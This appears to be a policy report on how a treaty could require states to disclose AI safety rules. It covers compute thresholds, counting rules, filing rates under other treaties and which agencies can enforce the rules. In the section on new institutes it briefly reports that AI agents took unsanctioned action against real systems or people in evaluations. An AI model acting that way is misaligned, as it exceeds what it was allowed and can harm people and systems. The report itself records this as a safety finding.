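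Article 24 of the Council of Europe's treaty (2024) requires each party to report within two years of joining, and "periodically thereafter", on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private actors. The article doesn't list specific items to report or set a fixed interval for later reports. It leaves the format and process to a Conference of the Parties, which must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The Council of Europe's explanatory report defines consensus as the absence of sustained objection, so one government that keeps objecting could delay the rules under which the parties will choose a reporting format. The explanatory report also confirms that the conference has no set schedule of meetings.

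Postponing the list probably made the convention easier to conclude, as it did for the Paris Agreement. But until the conference chooses a format, nobody can say whether the reports will be comparable. The parties could adopt a precise questionnaire or let each government write its report however it chooses.

No reports are due yet under the Council of Europe's AI convention. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU isn't one. Even if the other four ratifications had come on the last day of 2026, the convention would have taken effect on 1 April 2027 and its first reports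 would have been due by the spring of 2029.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business publication that draws on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification can take time because it can require parliamentary votes and new domestic rules. Governments may also be wary of the conference, which would interpret the convention and monitor what they did, though it could not punish them. The second reason is conjecture, but if it is right, it could also make governments reluctant to ratify a disclosure treaty, which would consist almost entirely of monitoring.

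The convention has nevertheless produced a few answers to one required question. Many negotiators wanted it to cover companies fully, and others did not. As a compromise, Article 3 requires each party to declare, on signing or ratifying, whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". A committee of PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, regretted that the draft did not treat public and private actors equally. The declaration still counts as an information element, because a party may choose either answer.

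Three signatories had answered by October. Norway declared in one sentence that it would apply the principles and obligations to private actors. The EU said it would do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine said it would take other appropriate measures but didn't specify them. Only the EU named a text that someone could check. A follow-up instruction to cite the law or write "none yet" would have made the three declarations much more useful, and would have added perhaps a line each to Norway's and Ukraine's.

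### Who files, and what it costs

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, has some of the clearest figures on how many states file required reports. Each state must submit an initial report on its laws and controls, much like a national statement, and then a yearly report on imports and exports. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026), a presentation by an officer of the treaty's secretariat, counts 94 initial reports from the 116 states that owed one. The slide gives the rate as 85%, but 94 of 116 is 81%. Of the 115 states due to report on 2025, 61% had done so by late August, almost three months after the deadline. A year earlier, *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2025) put the annual rate at 64%.

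The treaty also requires states to report new measures "when appropriate", but they have submitted only eight updates in more than a decade. National arms controls have probably changed more often than that. A vague duty to update seems to let initial reports become outdated.

States have a better record of filing first reports under Resolution 1540. The 1540 Committee counted 185 by August 2025, and the other eight states had never filed, though the committee had approached them directly. Fewer states have responded to other requests under the resolution. In November 2025, the committee reported that 156 had named a contact point and 39 had submitted voluntary action plans.

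| What states file | How often | Status | Share that filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 first report | Once | Requested by the Security Council | 185 of 193 (96%) |
| Resolution 1540 contact point | Once, with updates | Encouraged | 156 of 193 (81%) |
| Resolution 1540 action plan | Occasionally | Voluntary | 39 of 193 (20%) |
| Arms Trade Treaty initial report | Once, with updates | Binding | 94 of 116 (81%) |
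| Arms Trade Treaty annual report | Yearly | Binding | 61% of 115 |
| Biological weapons forms | Yearly | "Politically binding" | 104, a little over half |

States are evidently more likely to file a report once than every year. Part of the difference comes from timing, since governments have had two decades to send a first report under Resolution 1540 and only months to send the latest arms trade report. A legally binding duty doesn't guarantee compliance, as more than a third of the arms trade reports were missing. A high filing rate also doesn't show that the reports are good. Almost every state has sent the 1540 Committee a report, but a panel of experts had to put the contents into comparable form.

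Repeated reports are especially hard on small states. Interviewees told Shearer and colleagues that the same few officials often handle the biological weapons forms, reports under Resolution 1540 and the yearly self-assessment under the International Health Regulations, which overlap in subject but differ in format. They also said that the first report takes far more effort than later ones, because officials must find out which laboratories and ministries hold the information. The interviews don't measure how many hours a form takes or how many states would file if it were shorter, but they suggest that negotiators should count the other AI reports a ministry already owes before adding one.

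Japan led a proposal to ease the burden on newcomers to the biological weapons exchange by letting them start with a single form and add others over time. Supporters argue that some data are better than none. But partial returns can be compared only if every state starts with the same part. If each government began with its easiest form, a reader might have information on one state's vaccine factories and another's legislation. An AI treaty could instead specify a short set of items that every state must complete in the first round, perhaps the coverage threshold, the agency and the dates.

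### Politics behind the filing rates

The treaties differ in much more than their forms, so these figures are not enough to conclude that short, one-off reports succeed and long annual ones fail. Resolution 1540 and the biological weapons forms both deal with national controls on dangerous biology, yet 185 states have reported under Resolution 1540 and only 104 filed the biological weapons forms in 2023. The request for the 1540 reports came from the Security Council, while the request for the forms came from a conference whose members dispute whether it binds them. No one has given similar states long and short versions of the same form to see which they return.

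A reasonable question can also fail for political reasons. Russia proposed that the biological weapons forms should cover military biological work that a state conducts abroad. Several interviewees regarded the proposal as politically motivated and feared that it would cast suspicion on legitimate scientific cooperation. One interviewee would have liked the information in principle but couldn't take the proposal seriously because of its apparent motive. A question about AI testing in military laboratories might provoke the same reaction if a rival state proposed it.

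These treaties are also a sample biased toward success, because in each one governments managed to agree on some kind of reporting. Talks that collapsed over a questionnaire produced no filing rate to study. Filing rates also count every state equally. This matters less for biological weapons, where any country might host a dangerous laboratory, than for frontier AI, where a few countries host most of the leading developers.

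## Coverage thresholds: comparing the laws and counting the models

Coverage thresholds can't be compared on compute alone, though they look like the easiest of the six candidate elements to compare. The EU's AI Act applies its safety duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while SB 53, California's frontier AI law, starts at 10^26. The laws also differ in what they count, whom they bind and how firm the threshold is.

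### The EU's two lines

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds for general-purpose models, one set in guidance and one in the Act itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above the Act's own threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and pose systemic risk, meaning it could do widespread harm to public health, safety or society. The provider must also evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack.

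An official who is asked for "the threshold" could truthfully give either number, though one is a hundred times the other. A treaty on safety policy should therefore require states to disclose the threshold at which safety duties begin.

Neither threshold is absolute. One of the European Commission's examples is a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the lower threshold, but isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. At the upper threshold, a provider may argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. The provider has to prove this, must carry out its duties in the meantime, and can't rely on the safeguards it has added. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

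Another state could adopt the EU's 10^25 threshold without letting developers appeal or letting the government designate models below it. Both governments would write "10^25" in their national statements, but a developer with a weak model just above the threshold could escape the safety duties only in the EU. The form could capture this difference by asking whether developers can challenge their model's classification and whether the government can add models below the threshold.

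The EU AI Act applies to models on the EU market, wherever their providers are based. A model used only inside a company can count as being on the market if the company needs it to provide a service to others or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. Research models are exempt until they reach the market. Models released under a free, open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

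### What counts towards the total

The European Commission generally asks providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used for initial training, for fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) and for generating private synthetic training data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If it builds a model from the weights of existing models, the compute used to train those weights also counts.

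Providers do not have to count the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments with synthetic data, or the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers during training. They also do not have to count the training of the parent model in distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, usually larger one. Suppose a developer trains a parent with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model on its answers. Under the EU's rule, the smaller model stays below the 10^25 threshold. If the parent's training counted, the total would be about 3.1 × 10^26, more than 30 times the threshold.

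Both counting rules are defensible. A count that excludes the parent model measures the resources used to make this particular model, while one that includes it gives a better idea of where the model's abilities came from.

The guidelines are less clear about training after release. They treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model, and tell providers to monitor total training compute throughout the model's life. On that reading, the EU counts later training, as the imaginary State A did. However, the passage of the Act that the guidelines quote describes cumulative compute as including compute used to enhance a model "prior to deployment". The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the EU answered "yes" when asked whether it counts later training, it should therefore cite both the Act and the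 guidelines, and mark the guidelines as non-binding.

The guidelines use a separate test for a company that modifies another company's model. The modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It expects few modifiers to reach the threshold today, though more may do so as they spend more on compute.

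### California, South Korea and China

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in the original training run and in the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Unlike the EU's guidelines, it doesn't specify whether generating synthetic data counts. All frontier developers must publish certain information when they release a new model, but only those whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a full safety framework.

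New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, measured a developer's size by its spending on training compute. Later amendments replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold and kept the 10^26 compute threshold. A US national statement would have to include these laws and Illinois's SB 315 to give a fair picture, because there is no federal equivalent. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, but a second order revoked it in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

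South Korea's decree under its AI Basic Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people, so a model can exceed the threshold without triggering the duties. The act exempts AI built solely for defence or national security.

China's main requirement for generative AI has no compute threshold. Under interim measures from 2023, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register those services and pass a security assessment. The measures don't apply to models that their developers never offer to the public in China. If a treaty required states to disclose their compute thresholds, the Chinese government could truthfully answer "none", even though it reviews far smaller models than the EU does.

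| Rules | Main test for safety duties | What counts | Size of developer | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, open to challenge | Compute that builds capability, except a distilled model's parent | Irrelevant | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Original training and the developer's later changes | More duties above $500 million in revenue | The state legislature |
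| South Korea's decree | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus other conditions | Cumulative training compute | Irrelevant to the compute line | The government, by decree |
| China's interim measures | A public service that could influence opinion | Not applicable | Irrelevant | The regulators, by new measures |

Even a specialist can find it hard to tell whether a state has a threshold. In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, described Britain's approach as voluntary testing that avoids the problem of outdated thresholds. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) described Britain's emerging rules as working around "comparable benchmarks" to the EU and US numbers. The first description may refer to current practice and the second to plans. If a treaty required states to disclose only the rules in force on a given date, Britain would have one answer, presumably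 "none".

### Three models under four sets of rules

Three imaginary models illustrate the differences. A company with $50 billion in revenue trains Model A with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A start-up with $200 million in revenue uses investors' money to train Model B with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A third company fine-tunes Model B with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP and sells the result as Model C. All three companies offer their models to the public in all four places.

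| Rules | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Covered | Covered | Modifier has no provider duties, if it knows or can estimate B's compute |
| California | Not covered | Covered, but without the framework duty | Modifier not covered |
| South Korea | Not covered | Covered if it meets the other conditions | Depends on whether B's compute carries over |
| China | Covered as a public service | Covered as a public service | Covered as a public service |

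The EU and China both cover the first two models, the EU because of their compute and China because the public can use them. If Model B's developer withdrew it from public use in China and sold it only to a few banks, China's rules would no longer apply, although the model would be just as capable.

Under California's SB 53, the richest developer has no duties for Model A, while a start-up with a fraction of its revenue has some duties for Model B. This is because a developer must first exceed the compute threshold, and only then does revenue determine how much it must do. Model A would be covered if either test were enough, and neither model would be covered if a developer had to pass both before it had any duties. A form with one box for 10^26 and another for $500 million would be filled in identically in all three cases, so it also needs a box for how the tests combine.

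New York's amended act also reserves duties for large developers, and these would miss Model B for the same reason.

Under the EU's rules, whether Model C's modifier becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk can depend on what the original developer discloses. The modifier used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the line of 10^26, which is a third of Model B's compute. But if nobody has told the modifier how much compute Model B took and it can't make an estimate, the European Commission substitutes a third of the general 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The modifier used six times that much, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk.

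The answer would be simpler if the start-up had fine-tuned Model B itself, because the EU would treat the new version as the same model and California would add the extra compute to the total. The form should therefore have separate questions for changes by the original developer and changes by anyone else.

### How many models are above the lines

The legal texts don't specify how many models they cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a news article about the Commission's guidelines, reported a count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Epoch had identified at least 201 models that reached the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might have. The total could therefore be between 201 and 327, not counting any that Epoch missed.

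Far fewer models exceed 10^25, but the number is rising. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass that threshold in the coming months.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts, with 90% intervals, that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. It estimates how much compute will be available for AI, then divides the part used for training among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. The forecasts are probably too low because the underlying database omits some models. They could also be wrong in either direction if developers now divide their compute differently, for instance by using more of it to run models than to train them.

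If the forecasts are about right, raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would exclude somewhat more than half of the models it would otherwise cover in 2028. The number of covered models would still grow, because the number above any fixed threshold rises at an accelerating rate in the forecasts. A government that reviews every covered model would need more staff each year or have to keep raising the threshold.

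Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The paper also reports that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in roughly 20 months, so the new threshold would soon be as far behind the frontier as the old one was. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold but sets no formula for doing so.

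The Commission has been slow to use that power. A review of the compute threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on press coverage of an internal note. As of April, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The EU amended many of the Act's rules in July, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no change to the 10^25 threshold.

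The same law-firm bulletin gives two different dates in 2026 for the guidelines on general-purpose models, while the European Commission's page dates them 18 July 2025. Unless the Commission reissued them, the bulletin is wrong. An official reading foreign law in translation could easily make a similar mistake, so each answer should give the date of the text it cites.

The number of models above a threshold is also a poor guide to how many developers a state supervises, since ten models could come from one company or from ten. This matters to a regulator because one company may use the same safety framework for all its models, while ten companies will each need their own.

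### How accurate the numbers are

Even developers can only estimate how much compute their models used. The European Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it to be accurate to within 30%. A model with a reported total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used as little as 6.3 × 10^24 or as much as 1.17 × 10^25. Any reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leaves some doubt about whether the model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

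Outsiders have less to go on. One of the methods in the guidelines multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

The press might report that a company trained a model on 50,000 chips for 60 days. If each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, training took about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% of peak speed, or 1.3 × 10^26 at 50%. California's threshold lies between these two estimates. If the run could have lasted anywhere from 45 to 75 days, the range widens to between 5.8 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, almost a factor of three.

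These ranges are illustrative, but Epoch's count at 10^23 shows a similar problem. Of the 327 models that were at or possibly at that threshold, Epoch was unsure about 126, or 39%. Anyone checking a state's list of covered models against outside estimates would therefore find many honest disagreements, and might struggle to tell them from false reports.

Governments depend on developers' own figures for compute. Ansari found that the EU, Britain and the United States all lacked an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' existing records of how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, would help, but they don't cover a developer's own data centres or combine its use of several cloud companies. Chips that count their own operations would be a better check, but leading chip firms would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop them, and getting enough of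 them into use would take another four years. Until then, readers could rarely check whether a particular model is above a state's threshold.

### Getting past the line without more training

Critics also question whether training compute still shows which models are dangerous. Ansari summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a very capable model while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge an existing model, or use more compute when the model answers questions.

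The first three are smaller loopholes in the EU than they appear in this summary. The guidelines count the compute behind any weights that a developer builds into its model, so starting from someone else's work doesn't reset the total to zero. The one-third rule for modifiers is more lenient, as Model C showed, and distillation remains the clearest gap. New York's original bill addressed that gap by covering some models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

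Compute at the time of use, or inference compute, is a harder problem because it involves no extra training. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem on 5% of its attempts and the user can recognise a correct answer. After 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The user now has something close to a reliable solution, although the model and its training compute are unchanged. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers, or connecting it to tools and a memory, can have a similar effect.

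Ansari suggests that 10^24 FLOP of training plus heavy inference might match a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training. These figures are illustrative, not experimental, so negotiators shouldn't assume that heavy inference can always make up for a 100-fold cut in training compute. Users also have to pay for the extra inference every time, and repeated attempts are much less useful when nobody can tell which answer is right. But someone planning a single attack might be willing to pay, so the cost is a weak safeguard against the worst uses.

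The threshold still has some use. Ansari recommends it as a first screen, and Pistillo and colleagues would keep it alongside capability tests and monitoring after release. Hooker, however, doubts that training compute has any stable relationship to risk. A weak link between compute and danger matters less for a treaty than for a law, because the treaty question is only about where each state has set its threshold.

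A direct question about inference would add little to the treaty's disclosure form at present, because none of the EU, US and British instruments that Ansari reviews mentions inference and the answers would be identical. A box for "any other trigger" would let the first state to regulate inference report it.

### Thresholds based on companies or capabilities

One alternative is to regulate companies instead of individual models. A rule for every developer whose revenue or AI research spending exceeds a threshold would also cover its distilled models and use of inference. Revenue appears in audited accounts, and a company can't easily reduce it by changing how it trains a model. Some important safety measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, apply to a whole company anyway.

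A revenue threshold would miss Model B. A start-up can raise enough money to train a very large model long before it earns much, and a government laboratory may have no revenue at all. The threshold could also cover companies that don't develop AI, such as a supermarket chain with more than $500 million in revenue. SB 53 excludes such companies by applying a compute test first, and it gives start-ups lighter requirements without exempting them, but it doesn't address Model A. Research spending would be a more relevant threshold than revenue, though companies could dispute which salaries and chips to count.

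Comparing company thresholds also requires more than the amount. California combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. Another state might count only the subsidiary that trains the model, and a company could then stay below the threshold by keeping its sales elsewhere in the group. A treaty form would need to include the amount, currency and year, whether affiliates' revenue counts, and whether the threshold applies to total revenue or only revenue from AI.

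Capability thresholds target dangerous abilities directly. If governments worry that models will help people make biological weapons, they could regulate any model that can do so, however it was trained. The EU's Act already contains a version of this idea, defining high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission says this standard will rise as models improve. The 10^25 line is meant as a convenient way to identify models with these capabilities. Because the line stays fixed while the standard rises, it will catch more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced, and their providers will have stronger grounds for an appeal.

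Replacing the compute threshold with a capability test would also cause problems. The EU expects developers to estimate compute before the main training run and requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold. Capabilities can only be forecast until there is a model to test. Test results also depend on which questions the testers choose and how hard they try to get good answers out of the model. The Act allows the Commission to add benchmarks, but according to LexisNexis, the Commission's plans for 2026 set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria.

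A capability threshold is also the easiest kind to state vaguely. Two governments could both write that they cover "models capable of assisting serious cyberattacks" while using tests of very different difficulty. Their answers would be comparable only if each named the test, its version and the score that triggers the rules. A government that can't supply these doesn't yet have a usable threshold, and the form should let it write "none set".

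### Would a list of covered models be better?

A treaty could avoid comparing these definitions by asking each state to list the models its rules currently cover. In the earlier example, the EU would list Models A and B, and California would list only Model B. A buyer could see which models each state covers without understanding distillation or delegated acts. The list would include any models the government had added even though they fell below the threshold, and omit any removed on appeal.

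The EU is already supposed to produce something similar. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* reproduces a provision that obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to protection for trade secrets. A treaty could ask the EU to provide a link to that list.

A state's list of covered models describes only models that already exist. Two states could list the same models even if one sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and the other at 3 × 10^25. A company planning to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would fall under only the first state's rules, but it couldn't tell this from the lists. An empty list is even harder to interpret, because it may mean that the state has a very high threshold, that nobody offers large models there, or that developers haven't told the regulator about them.

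Model names also make lists hard to compare. Companies often release several versions under one name, or the same model under different names in different products. The EU treats successive versions from one provider as a single model, so it might list one entry where another state lists five. Companies may also object to naming models that they use only internally. States could keep those names secret by reporting only the number of covered models and developers on a fixed date, but the counts would be comparable only if every state counted versions in the same way. A count would also omit some of the detail that makes a list useful to buyers.

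The number is therefore more useful to a developer deciding what to build, while the list is more useful to a buyer or foreign regulator who wants to know about an existing model. If negotiators have room for only one, they should choose the number with its counting rule, because a reader can apply it to any model whose compute is known. The list works better as an addition, and states that already publish one should be able to link to it.

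Neither the legal text nor a list shows that anyone enforces the rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the EU sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The recipients included more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Those companies were apparently covered by the EU's rules but had not fully complied. Compute estimates also show only which models should be covered, not how their developers behave.

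### Which sub-items to ask for

"State your coverage threshold, if any" is too short to produce comparable answers. The three models and the distillation example suggest adding the sub-items below, nearly all of which an official could answer with a number, a name or a choice from a list.

| Sub-item | Form of answer | What readers would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers safety duties | Compute, company size, capability, public use, other or none | China's rules would look like an absence of rules |
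| Value and unit | Number, or named test and score | Readers could not tell 10^25 from 10^26 |
| How several tests combine | Either, both, or one adds duties to the other | California's treatment of Models A and B |
| Later training by the same developer | Counts or does not count | A model could pass the line after release unnoticed |
| Parent models in distillation | Count or do not count | A distilled model could be covered in one state only |
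| Changes by another company | Separate line, if any | The uncertain position of Model C |
| Power to add or remove models | Yes or no for each | Two states with 10^25 could treat the same model differently |
| Covered models on a fixed date | Link, list or count | Readers could not see the rule's present effect |

The two counting questions apply only to states with a compute threshold, so China could skip them. A state with no rules would answer "none" to the first question and stop there. For every other answer, states should cite the provision and say whether its text is binding, which would have helped clarify the EU's position on training after release.

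Some information would be less useful here. A government's reasons for choosing 10^25 belong in the optional note because they don't change which models the rules cover. The name of the body that can revise the threshold also seems optional. It gives some idea of how easily the threshold might change, since a commission or ministry can usually act faster than a legislature, but the EU's experience shows that a body with this power may not use it. A question about how the government verifies compute could wait until some states have a method other than asking the developer.

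## Responsible agencies and legal force: what mapping studies show

A developer whose model crosses a coverage threshold will want to know whether the duties bind it and who can act if it ignores them. A national statement could describe each duty's legal force and name the responsible agency. Researchers who tried to determine both for twenty jurisdictions found that neither was straightforward.

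### Twenty jurisdictions, section by section

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for rules on general-purpose AI in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, defined as a company that has trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Kenya and Peru. It covers the kind of state that would file most of the statements under a treaty, but excludes the United States and China, whose statements would matter most.

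Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. The researchers generally treated each section of a document as one record and noted whom it addressed, how firmly it was worded and the consequences of ignoring it, whereas most trackers record only that a country has an AI law.

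Where the researchers found nothing in an area, they marked it a "confirmed absence" only after they had finished the whole search and shown their report on that jurisdiction to an outside expert. Otherwise they marked it "coverage uncertain". South Africa, which withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, has confirmed absences in all four areas. In a treaty, a nil return, where a state reports that it has nothing to disclose, would also confirm an absence.

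Schwab and colleagues report 382 provisions and 205 absences. Twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations, so most of the absences presumably record that a single document doesn't cover an area, not that national law has a gap there.

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluating models are binding. These percentages depend partly on drafting style, since a law with many short sections yields more records than one with a few long ones. Schwab and colleagues warn that their counts show where rules are dense, not how strong they are.

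The study is a working paper and has other limits. The team chose its jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't represent all countries. It based its categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU look unusually complete. A language model proposed the coding for 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher then checked each one. Nobody on the team read Korean well, although South Korea is the only jurisdiction outside the EU that has written its own binding rules for model developers. Only one researcher handled each jurisdiction, so the results can't show how often two people would code the same law the same way.

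### What was hard to code

Governments often use firm language in documents that have no legal force. Most of the study's 94 "must" provisions are outside binding law. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI for government sets requirements but creates no legally enforceable duty. A Japanese expert told the researchers that people who receive ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates also issues its AI guidance as advice, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. If a treaty required states to report only whether a rule is binding, Japan and the UAE could both truthfully answer "no", and so could a state whose guidance everyone ignores.

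Enforceability was just as hard to classify consistently. The researchers classed 55 recommendations as "enforceable soft law" because the issuing body had enforcement powers, but in a separate field about what backed each recommendation, they found an enforcement route for only 32. One trained team produced both numbers using a codebook in its fourteenth major version, so a hundred ministries working from a page of instructions would probably be less consistent.

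Some binding laws impose duties on parties other than model providers. Britain has twelve binding provisions, more than any other jurisdiction in the sample except the EU and Brazil. All twelve come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Britain could truthfully report that it has binding law on general-purpose AI, but a reader comparing it with the EU would wrongly infer that this law binds model providers.

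The paper is inconsistent about South Korea on this point. In the abstract, Schwab and colleagues write that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but their findings state that Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to the company that built the model. They also count ten jurisdictions with no binding rules of their own but name only nine. The tenth is probably the Emirates, whose only binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai. A treaty form would have to specify whether a free zone's rules count, as it would for California's laws.

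Finally, the researchers had to decide which rules were about general-purpose AI. Only 42 of the 101 documents define it or a close equivalent, including only five of the twenty binding ones. The researchers included twelve documents solely because they define "generative AI", a term that also covers modest image tools. When they reran the main results without those twelve, the pattern became clearer. A ministry can't check its national statement against different definitions in this way, so the treaty would have to say which models each question concerns.

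Most of these problems come from asking for a label. It would be better to ask, for each safety duty, whether it is in force and binding, whom it binds and what the maximum penalty is, with a citation. Asking whether a duty is in force matters because Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted demanding duties for developers in bills that haven't passed. Asking whom a duty binds would resolve the problem of how to classify Britain.

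The penalty matters because equally binding laws can carry very different fines. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), fines under the AI Act reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion. South Korea's act, as passed, caps administrative fines at 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a large company could treat as negligible.

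### Old bodies and new institutes

Schwab and colleagues also catalogued 144 governing bodies. Governments created 31 of them specifically for AI. Another 84 already existed and later acquired a formal AI mandate, and 29 deal with AI without having one. They write in the abstract that four in five hold mandates older than general-purpose AI, but these counts show that the bodies are older, not their AI mandates.

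Most of the bodies with enforcement powers are older ones that were not created for AI. About 48% of all the bodies have such powers, but only four of the 31 created for AI do: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that has been proposed in a bill but not yet created. By subtraction, roughly 65 of the 113 older bodies have enforcement powers, usually over banks, broadcasters, websites or personal data.

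Most of the new institutes have expertise but little legal authority. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. In July 2026 it reported nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. It can publish such findings but can't order a developer to change the model.

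This may not be entirely a defect, because a company might show more to testers who can't punish it, and a government can act on their findings through another department. Schwab and colleagues coded what documents provide for, so their study doesn't show how often that happens. If another department would act, a foreign reader needs to know about that department.

Their coding scheme has no category for an evaluation institute, so it lists the British institute among nine "dedicated AI regulators", five of which can't enforce anything. A treaty that asked each state to name its AI regulator would likewise invite states to name bodies without enforcement powers.

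### Six bodies side by side

The table compares six of the best-known bodies by what they can make a developer do.

| Body | Legal footing | Information and testing | Orders and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Can demand documents and evaluate models itself | Can require fixes, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its provider |
| UK AI Security Institute | No statutory mandate | By agreement with companies | None |
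| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of the Commerce Department | By agreement with companies | None |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | Part of a state-funded research institute | Carries out research and evaluation | None: the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Part of a government-backed technology agency | By agreement with companies | None |
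| Cyberspace Administration of China | Interim measures of 2023 and other laws | Can inspect services and ask about training data and algorithms | Can order corrections or suspend a service, with fines under other laws |

The Korean row is the best argument for requiring states to disclose more than an agency's name. Britain and South Korea could each name a safety or security institute, but a Korean ministry can order a developer to correct a violation and fine it for refusing, while Britain's binding AI provisions don't apply to model developers.

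Regulators in China and the EU act at different times, which their similar rows don't show. China's regulators review a public service before it launches. The EU doesn't require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, though the AI Office can restrict or withdraw it afterwards. A form should therefore have separate questions on whether regulators can block a release and whether they can withdraw a model.

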